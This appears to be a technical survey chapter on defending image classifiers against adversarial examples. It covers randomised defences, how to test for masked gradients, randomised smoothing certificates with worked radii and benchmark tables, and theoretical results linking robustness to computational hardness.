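A defender could derive the noise from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same image always produces the same noise. The attacker would then change one pixel value by the smallest possible step to get new noise. Limiting the number of attempts helps more, and retrying is no threat where the attacker has only one chance.

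Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker with full access to the model. They used PGD to attack three defences, each in its original random version and in a version with fixed noise. The two versions of smoothing were equally robust with about five or more votes. The two versions were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then repairs the image with an energy-based model. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It kept 88% accuracy with its original random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with three.

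They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise. The other 21 points are suspect, because an attacker could easily compute gradients for three known patterns and average them. If three patterns are enough to restore the full score, the attack probably failed to adapt to a very small amount of randomness. The 67% may be too high for the same reason, since it was measured with a single type of attack.

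### The case for random classifiers

There are still theoretical reasons to randomise. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, proved that noise limits how far any attack can shift the distribution of a network's answers. Suppose that the defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ at some layer, and that the attack can move the values there by a Euclidean distance of at most $\Delta$. The answer distributions for the original and the attacked image then differ by at most

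$$\frac{\lambda\,\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, indexed by $\lambda$. The later layers cannot increase this difference, because processing a noisy signal adds no information about where it came from.

For Gaussian noise on the input, a standard formula for two shifted Gaussians shows that an attack can change the probability of any answer by at most $2\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)-1$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and an L2 budget of $\Delta=0.5$, this limit is 38 percentage points, so a network that is right on 95% of noisy copies stays right on at least 57% under any attack. But noise at $\sigma=0.5$ is extremely strong. At $\sigma=0.15$ the limit is 90 points, so the network has to be right on more than 90% of noisy copies before the bound guarantees anything. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a change with an L2 length of 1.74,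 which raises the limit to 92 points even at $\sigma=0.5$.

Pinot and colleagues tested their networks with the averaging attack and describe them as competitive with adversarial training, given the amount of noise. Their guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, but it applies to each answer separately, so an attacker who retries can still exploit the remaining chance of an error.

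Game theory offers a different argument. Suppose a defender has two networks, and the attacker can fool either one on every image but can't fool both with the same change. The attacker wins every time if the defender commits to one network, but only half the time if the defender picks one at random for each answer. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) builds a defence on such mixtures. It notes that a mixture is still open to attacks on either network, so the defender has to choose the mixture's weights to make each attack unlikely to succeed. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when attacker and defender can both randomise, neither gains from moving second. The defender can limit the loss to the level that the attacker can force, or get arbitrarily close to it.

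Real networks often share weaknesses, which reduces the benefit of picking one at random. For any change to the input, the random pick's probability of failure is the weighted average of the members' probabilities, so its overall risk is at most the weighted average of their separate risks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) states a version of this result, that a random ensemble is never worse than its worst member. It can still be worse than its best member, and the defender should then use that member alone. Averaging the members' scores carries no such guarantee, and the same paper constructs two linear classifiers whose average is easier to attack than either.

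### When a deterministic classifier does as well

A defender can often replace the random choice with a fixed vote. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), the defender draws $t$ settings of the randomness in advance, keeps them, and returns the majority answer. If $t$ grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker, the fixed vote very probably has an adversarial loss closely related to that of the random classifier. The logarithm appears because the chance that the vote misrepresents the random classifier on any one option falls exponentially as $t$ grows. The logarithm can still be large. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may take 17 values, it is about 8,700, and the number of runs needed for each answer is proportional to that.

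With two classes, if the random classifier is right 60% of the time under every permitted change to an image, a large vote is almost always right and therefore better. If the classifier is right only 40% of the time under the most damaging change, the vote is almost always wrong under that change, and the random classifier is better. But an attacker who can try that change three times has about a 94% chance of getting past the random classifier at least once. Randomness therefore has a clear advantage only on images that the model would get wrong more than half the time under attack, and only if the attacker has very few attempts.

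### Testing a noise defence

Many of these defences failed because their inventors had tested them with attacks that could not handle the noise. Athalye and colleagues list signs of masked gradients that anyone can check:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A transfer or query attack does more damage than an attack with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success.
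- Trying 100,000 or more random changes finds errors where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Chernyak and colleagues' network for handwritten digits shows the first two signs. A defence with none of these signs may still be weak, because the list is incomplete.

For a random defence, the tester should also compute gradients through the noise, average them, and add attack steps until accuracy stops falling. They must then test the finished image on fresh draws of the noise, and report both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts. Lucas and colleagues recommend also testing a deterministic version of the defence, with the noise fixed. If the same attack succeeds far more often against that version, the randomness was probably hiding errors that a better attack would find.

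A claim of protection against only limited attackers also needs these tests, because the full-access result shows how much of the protection depends on the limit. Athalye and colleagues would grant every attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries. For transfer attacks, this means training several surrogates in the same way as the target, attacking them all at once, and using changes that go well past the surrogates' boundaries. The most useful result is a curve of the attacker's success against the number of gradients, queries or attempts, next to the same curve for an adversarially trained network of similar accuracy. A defender can then see how much effort it takes to defeat the noise and compare that with what a real attacker could manage.

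## Voting over noisy copies: guarantees that hold against any attacker

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It has been proven that no attacker can change the answer within a certain L2 radius of the input, whereas attack tests cannot rule out a better attack. The radius is fairly small, however, and certifying a single answer can take 100,000 runs of the network.

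### From differential privacy to a vote

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced an early version called PixelDP. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database, so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixel values as the records. They add noise to the input or to an inner layer, run the network several times and average the class scores. If $A_k(x)$ is the random score of class $k$, then for every permitted change from $x$ to $x'$,

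$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \le e^{a}\,\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')] + b.$$

Stronger noise or a smaller permitted change makes the constants $a$ and $b$ smaller. With $b=0$, an attack can lower the winner's average score by at most a factor of $e^a$ and raise a rival's by at most the same factor. For $a=1$, the winner therefore stays ahead if its original score is more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times the runner-up's, as with scores of 0.89 and 0.11.

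This bound understates how robust the averaged classifier is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. *Position* (2025) compares several ways of deriving such guarantees and rates this type as the best performing.

1. Train a network, the base classifier $f$, on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
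2. To answer a query, classify $n$ noisy copies and count the votes. Return the winner, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance. With 100 copies, votes for only two classes and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes.
3. To certify an answer, use 100 copies to guess the winning class, then classify 100,000 fresh copies. From its votes, compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the winner's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
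4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

### The theorem and a worked radius

Let $g(x)$ be the class that $f$ returns most often for noisy copies of $x$. If the winner's share is at least $p_A$ and every other class has a share of at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

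$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ gives the simpler radius in step 4. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this shortcut certifies nothing when the winner has half the votes or fewer. If the winner has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%, the full formula still gives a radius of $0.58\sigma$.

The proof for two classes asks how many votes an attack could cost the winner. Adding a change $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The defender knows only that $f$ is right on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so the proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes in the move. Its errors must lie where they are rare in the original cloud but common in the moved one. For Gaussian noise, that is everything beyond a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$,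 by an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma on the best statistical tests. This plane lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image, so after the move the winner keeps a share of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the same formula that Ford and colleagues derived for a flat boundary, but here the flat boundary is the worst case and not an assumption. No larger radius is provable from the vote shares alone, because for every longer change some base classifier with the same shares would give a different answer.

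Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the top class wins about 99,100 of 100,000 votes, which gives a lower bound of 0.99 on its true share. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$, the radius is about 1.16. In the worst case, a change of length 0.5 would reduce the top class's share to 91%, and a change of length 1.0 would reduce it to 63%.

If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the total change reaches a length of 1.16 when that amount is $1.16/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.021$. The certificate therefore does not cover the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Covering that limit requires a radius of 1.74, which means the network must misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000.

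### What the vote adds to noise training

The theorem applies to the vote $g$, not to a single run of the noise-trained network $f$. That network can still fail on inputs very close to the image, where almost no noisy copies land. An attacker who changes the image into such an input can fool a single run, but the change hardly affects the vote.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius depends on how often the classifier labels noisy copies correctly. A network trained only on clean images usually misclassifies too many noisy copies for the radius to be useful, so the defender still needs to train it on noisy images.

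Full access to the model and averaged gradients do not help an attacker whose changes stay within the certified radius, because the proof covers every change that small, including ones that no known attack would find. If an image is altered before it reaches the service, the vote still gives it the same answer as the original, provided the original lies within the certified radius of the altered image.

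Some weaknesses remain, since the defender can only estimate the vote:

- Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.
- An attacker may be able to push the vote close to a tie without leaving the radius, and Cohen and colleagues note that the defender would then abstain often.
- The permitted error rate applies to each answer, so resubmitting such an image gives an attacker more chances of a wrong one.

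The guarantee also only says that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius too.

### How many copies a large radius needs

Even if every copy gets the same label, the defender cannot conclude that the winner's share is exactly 100%. After $n$ unanimous votes, the lower bound on that share at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, which limits the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.001^{1/n})$. The last column of the table divides the radius by $\sqrt{3072}$.

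| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius at $\sigma=0.5$ | Equal change to every number in a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | 1.23 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | 1.60 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | 1.91 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ | 2.17 | 0.039 |

At this noise level, 10,000 copies cannot certify a budget of 8/255, even for a network that makes no errors. Using ten times as many copies increases the largest certifiable radius by only about a fifth.

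Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, using 100,000 copies each. Without a certificate, an ImageNet answer took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### Accuracy and the noise level

Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with a pre-trained network and 10,000 copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

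| Noise level $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. Raising $\sigma$ further eventually makes the radii themselves shrink. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes this to the shape of the region that the base classifier assigns to a class. If the region is narrow, strong noise moves most copies outside it, so the class loses the vote even at points well inside the region. In the paper's experiments, the average radius stopped growing at a noise level between 0.5 and 1.0.

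However, the average radius is a misleading way to compare methods. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image never changes its answer, so every cat gets the largest radius that the number of copies allows. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. It also reports that training methods that increased the average consistently made the network less robust on hard images.

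### Guarantees per pixel value

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Results from 2020 largely ruled this out for L-infinity budgets. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution protects every possible base classifier against a per-pixel budget $\epsilon$, its standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for 99% of the pixel values. For a budget of 8/255, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

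*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) similarly shows that if the defender uses only the probability of a correct vote, no smoothing method can certify a useful share of images at per-pixel budgets that shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt d$. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best possible dependence on dimension.

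These limits are less severe when $d$ grows only because the same picture has a higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate stronger noise. Going from 56 to 224 pixels per side turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over the block divides the noise by four. The defender can then use four times the noise and certify four times the L2 radius. Since $\sqrt d$ also grows fourfold, the guarantee per pixel value stays the same.

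Another way around the limits is to measure more than the vote shares. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling, which takes a second vote using noise from a truncated distribution. The method's inventors proved that it can certify L2 radii that grow with $\sqrt d$, which would keep the per-pixel guarantee from shrinking.

### Adversarial training of the vote

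The most direct way to increase the radii is to train the network against attacks on the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, search for the change that maximises

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[F(x'+\delta)_y\big],$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. They then train the network on noisy copies of the resulting image.

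An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues, which averaged the losses of the copies, was not effective. A two-class example shows why it matters whether an attack averages the losses or takes the loss of the average probability. Suppose one change leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.9 on nine copies and one in a million on the tenth, while another leaves it with 0.45 on all ten. The first change gives the higher average loss (1.48 against 0.80), although the correct class still wins nine votes to one. The second gives the higher loss of the average probability (0.80 against 0.21), and it flips the vote.

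On CIFAR-10, this training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it protects single runs and does not prepare the network for noise. The new method requires more computation during training, since an attack of ten steps with eight noisy copies per step takes 80 forward and backward passes per image, compared with ten for ordinary PGD.

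### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a second network trained to remove the noise, in front of an existing classifier, so the defender can certify that classifier without retraining it. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, including a chain of two networks.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, so the defender only has to find the step whose noise level matches $\sigma$. The model then estimates the clean image in a single step. This is faster than running all the steps and also gave higher accuracy, probably because each further step adds new noise and causes the model to add details that weren't in the original image.

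The table lists the results of earlier methods for comparison. It gives certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, with each system's accuracy on unchanged images in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 2.0 (44.0) | 16.0 (33.0) |
| Noise training with the tight radius (2019) | 43.0 (75.0) | 49.0 (67.0) |
| Adversarial training of the vote (2019) | 57.6 (75.6) | 56.0 (65.0) |
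| Specially trained denoiser (2020) | 41.0 (62.0) | 33.0 (60.0) |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 65.5 (91.2) | 71.1 (82.8) |

The diffusion figure for CIFAR-10 includes fine-tuning of the classifier. Part of the gain probably comes from large networks and extra training data, since adversarial training of the vote also reached 63.4% on CIFAR-10 with extra data. The diffusion denoiser outperforms earlier methods only at smaller radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. It is also slow, processing 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on a data-centre graphics processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

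In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trace part of the remaining error to the denoiser. If it estimates the noise as $\tilde\epsilon$ when the true noise was $\epsilon$, the classifier receives $x+\sigma(\epsilon-\tilde\epsilon)$ instead of $x$. They therefore use a search like PGD to find noise that the denoiser handles badly, and train the classifier on the results. They report new best certified results on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

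Sun, Mao and Vechev instead let the noise level vary between images. A second smoothed classifier picks $\sigma$ for each image, and the final radius is the smaller of the radius guaranteed for that choice and the radius guaranteed for the answer. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, many more than an earlier method that adapts the noise. But a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4%, so a defender who knows which radius matters does better with a single noise level chosen for that radius.

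### Using fewer copies

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) uses ten to a hundred times fewer copies, but the resulting radius is about 20% smaller. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) stops sampling once there are enough votes to decide whether an image is safe at a given radius. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this took 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. Both approaches keep the statistical guarantee.

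Predicting the outcome of the vote without holding it is riskier. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a model to do this and reports that the predicted radius was too large for 19% to 23% of test images, so the prediction is a useful estimate but not a guarantee.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once and calculate how noise would spread through it, treating all but the last layer as locally linear. They then draw votes from the calculated distribution, which takes very little time. They report certifying images almost ten times faster, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, without noise training. They also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing.

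That last result calls for caution. With 100,000 copies, ordinary sampling already measures the winner's share to within a fraction of a percentage point. A shortcut that certifies much larger radii for the same network and noise must either describe a different classifier or overestimate the share. The linear approximation is meant for small changes, but noise with $\sigma=0.5$ is about 24 times as long as the radius in the worked example. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification, but their confidence bound covers only sampling error, so the proof must account separately for the approximation error.

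### Certified accuracy and attack tests

For a given model, radius and set of images, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Accuracy in an attack test is an upper limit on that share, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

The gap between these limits can be large. Lecuyer and colleagues report that PixelDP withstood attacks as well as the best uncertified defence of its time, yet it certified only 2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), smoothed classifiers of network traffic withstood 91.4% to 100% of transfer attacks, while their certified accuracy was 59.4% to 81.7%. Part of this gap arises because the attack figures cover only inputs that the model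 classified correctly before the attack, whereas certified accuracy covers all inputs and counts abstentions as failures. Transfer attacks are also weaker than attacks with full access to the model, and the certificates used only 200 noisy copies.

Adversarial training looks far stronger than voting over noisy copies when the attacker's budget limits the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.74 covers every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and at 1.75 the variable-noise method of Sun, Mao and Vechev certified 8.8% of images. At 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack in *PRBench*, and the strongest model in *Auto-ART*'s selection had 70.69%. On ImageNet, covering every change of up to 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

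Much of this difference arises because the certificate has to cover more cases. A radius of 1.74 also allows an attacker to switch three input values from 0 to 1, which a budget of 8/255 forbids. The proof must also assume the most fragile base classifier consistent with the votes, and a real network is usually less fragile. Unlike the 8.8%, which holds against any attacker, the 46.34% holds only against the attacks in AutoAttack.

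A certificate also applies to an individual answer, whereas an attack test gives only an average over test images. A service can compute the radius for each image it receives, without knowing the correct class, and send the image to a person if the radius is too small.

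## What theory says about attackers with limited computing power

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees against attackers with unlimited computing power, whereas cryptographers usually settle for security against attackers with realistic computing power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier can be secure in this weaker sense, so that adversarial examples exist but nobody can find them in a reasonable time.

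Theorists usually take "reasonable" to mean polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$. Trying every $n$-bit key to break an encryption system takes up to $2^n$ steps. At $n=128$, $n^3$ is about two million, while $2^n$ is about $3.4\times10^{38}$.

### Three kinds of hardness

Results about hardness in this field concern three different tasks, and only one kind of hardness protects a defender.

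- The best possible attack may be hard to compute. This is little help to the defender, because an attacker only needs an attack that works.
- Every successful attack may be hard to find. This does protect the defender.
- A robust model may be hard to train. This harms the defender, and the models that the defender can train may be very easy to attack.

### The best attack on several classifiers

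Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied an attacker who knows a set of $n$ classifiers but not which of them the defender will use. One change may fool some of the classifiers and a different change the others, so the attacker also chooses at random, from a distribution $q$ over changes within an L2 budget. The best attack maximises the error rate of the classifier that resists it best:

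$$\max_q\;\min_c\;P_{v\sim q}\big(c(x+v)\ne y\big).$$

The attacker can build this distribution in rounds. In each round, the attacker looks for the single change that fools the classifiers with the largest total weight, then lowers the weight of those it fooled so that the others count for more in the next round. In the final attack, the attacker picks at random among the changes from all rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

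Finding the best change in each round is the difficult part. A set of $n$ linear classifiers with $k$ classes divides the inputs into at most $k^n$ regions, within which every classifier's answer stays the same. The attacker can compute the nearest point of each region efficiently, so the attack takes polynomial time for a fixed number of classifiers. Five classifiers with three classes give at most 243 regions, but 50 classifiers with two classes can give about $10^{15}$. Perdomo and Singer show that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow, so a polynomial-time solution would also solve a large family of problems that have no known polynomial-time solution.

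The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a target $B$. It constructs one classifier per number, each depending on a different coordinate of the input, and the defender uses each classifier with a probability equal to its number. The attacker can fool any subset of the classifiers, so finding a change to the input that gives an error rate of exactly $B$ solves the subset-sum problem. But an attacker doesn't need an error rate of exactly $B$, and in this example can fool all the classifiers at once by raising every coordinate slightly.

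Maximising the error rate is also hard, because satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible is an NP-hard problem. But worst-case hardness does not mean that a particular set of classifiers is hard to attack, as the example shows.

Perdomo and Singer also give a shortcut. For a classifier with weights $w_i$ and offset $b_i$, and labels $y=\pm1$, they use the loss

$$\max\big\{y\,(w_i\cdot(x+v)+b_i),\;0\big\},$$

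which measures how far the changed input still is on the correct side and is zero once the classifier has crossed over to the wrong answer. The weighted sum of these losses is convex, so PGD can get as close to its minimum as the attacker likes in polynomial time. If some permitted change fools all the classifiers together, the minimum is zero and the shortcut is nearly optimal.

They tested the attacks on 100 images each for five linear classifiers of handwritten digits and five ImageNet networks. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in per cent, of whichever classifier resisted best on each image.

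| Attack | Linear classifiers | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack computed on one classifier (best of five) | 100 | 99 |
| Attack on the average of all five | 55 | 55 |
| Best single change | 30 | 36 |
| Random mixture, shortcut | 52 | 24.2 |
| Random mixture, exact | 16.8 | not computable |

On the linear classifiers, the shortcut was far from optimal. The budget was too small to guarantee a change that fooled all five on every image, so the condition for near-optimality did not always hold. Nobody can compute the optimum for the networks, so the best single change is also an approximation there. Even so, the shortcut made every network wrong at least three quarters of the time. Randomising among these five networks would therefore have given the defender little protection, even if the optimal attack is hard to compute.

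### A game between a defender and a limited attacker

Garg and colleagues define protection against limited attackers using a game between a defender and an attacker, an approach borrowed from cryptography.

1. The defender draws training examples and trains a classifier $h$.
2. The defender draws a fresh input $x$ with label $y$ and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query $h$ and draw more examples, and then returns an input $x'$.

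The attacker wins if $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $b$ bits and $h$ gives $x'$ a wrong label. The classifier may also output a special symbol meaning that the input has been tampered with, and the attacker loses if a changed input triggers it. If $h$ already mislabels $x$, the attacker wins by returning $x$ unchanged, so ordinary errors also count as wins.

Adversarial risk is the highest winning probability of any attacker. For computational risk, only attackers of polynomial size count. A classifier has computational risk at most $R$ if every such attacker satisfies

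$$P(\text{attacker wins}) \le R(n)+\mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Unlike the lazy adversary of Raman and colleagues, who draws one change at random, this attacker may use any search that runs in polynomial time.

### A classifier that only an unlimited attacker can fool

Garg and colleagues start from any classifier $h$ that is accurate but vulnerable. Suppose it misclassifies a share $\alpha=2\%$ of ordinary inputs, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can make it fail on $\beta=90\%$. They build a related problem using digital signatures and an error-correcting code. A digital signature is a short string computed from a message with a secret signing key. Anyone can check it with a matching verification key, but no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the signing key. An error-correcting code adds redundancy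 to a message so that a reader can recover it even if someone has changed a fixed share of its bits.

To produce an example for the new problem:

1. Draw an input $x$ and its label $y$ from the original problem.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign $x$, which gives the signature $\sigma$.
3. Encode the verification key with the error-correcting code.
4. Output $x$, $\sigma$ and the encoded verification key as the new input, with the old label $y$. Leave out the signing key.

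The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns $h(x)$, and otherwise it reports tampering.

An efficient attacker has three options, and all of them fail. Changing only the signature does not change $x$, so $h(x)$ stays the same. Changing $x$ requires a valid signature for the new version, which the attacker cannot compute. Replacing the verification key with one whose signing key the attacker knows takes more changes than the budget allows, because of the code. The attacker's winning probability therefore stays at $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount.

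An attacker with unlimited computing power can find an adversarial example for $h$ and then try every possible signature until one passes the check. This attacker wins with probability at least $\beta$. The signature is short, so the attack changes few bits.

The efficient attacker fails even with a budget proportional to the length $n$ of the encoded key. For large $n$, that budget is enough to replace all of $x$, so the new classifier is no more stable than $h$. It is safe because it detects changes to the input.

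Some systems, such as a car that reads traffic signs, have to give a label even when an input looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues built a second problem for this case. Inputs with label 1 carry $n$ copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry $n$ copies of a random string that is not a valid signature. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which exceeds the budget, and would have to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. The computational risk is therefore almost zero, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can turn every 0 into a 1, which raises the risk to one half, the same as random guessing.

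### How artificial the problem is, and where randomness enters

Photographs do not normally come with signatures, and in the second problem the label only records whether the signature is valid. The signatures in the first problem do not prove who sent an input, because anyone can generate keys and sign a picture. An attacker who could replace the key along with the picture would succeed, and only the limit on how many bits the attacker can change prevents this.

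Garg and colleagues expect the objection that their example is ad hoc. They reply that nobody had proved before that computational hardness could help robustness at all. They leave open whether it can help in image classification. They also cite a less encouraging result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019): an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples that change only a small share of the input if the input's parts are independent and the attacker's budget limits how many of them may change.

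The construction depends on randomness, but not on noise. The signing key is generated at random so that the attacker cannot guess it. The classifier itself is deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers. It also contains no secret, so publishing its code would not weaken it.

### Protection of this kind requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, then some problems in NP are hard on average, not only in rare cases. Their theorem assumes that one can efficiently draw examples from the data and check whether a change is within the budget.

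The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into a puzzle. Anyone can quickly check whether $x'$ stays within the budget and fools the classifier, so a standard technique can express these conditions as a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the successful attacks. A solution exists with probability at least $\beta$, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most about $\alpha$. Garg and colleagues combine many independent formulas into puzzles that almost always have a solution but that efficient algorithms almost never solve.

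Proving such a gap for a real classifier without unproven assumptions would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Evidence that a practical defence is secure against limited attackers will have to come from hardness assumptions or from the failure of serious attempts to break it.

### When training a robust model is hard

Hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known training method produced vulnerable classifiers:

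- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
- Finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If a finite list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one for the task, a learner can find a good one by measuring how each candidate does under attack. This takes a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, which suggests that a shortage of data isn't what makes robust classifiers hard to learn. But checking every candidate may take exponential time.

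One task constructed to show that computation can be the obstacle has two classes of points in a space of $d$ dimensions. In most directions, both classes have the same Gaussian distribution. In a few hidden directions, chosen at random, the classes are well separated, but many of their statistical averages still match those of a Gaussian. A classifier that uses the hidden directions can withstand large changes to the input. One further coordinate reveals the label, so a simple linear classifier can learn the task, but an attacker can defeat that classifier with a tiny change to that coordinate.

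Bubeck and colleagues proved that the hidden directions are hard to find for any learner that works with statistical queries. Such a learner uses only averages over the data, each with a small error. Most common methods work this way, including the stochastic gradient descent that defenders use for noise training and adversarial training. Even if the averages are exponentially precise, the learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust. The proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour methods, but Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail as well.

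Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the result to every polynomial-time learner under a cryptographic assumption. In their task, one class consists of random strings of bits and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Someone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can tell the classes apart, but if the assumption holds, an efficient learner that has only examples cannot do much better than guess. As in the earlier result, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy to learn but leaves the learned classifier easy to attack.

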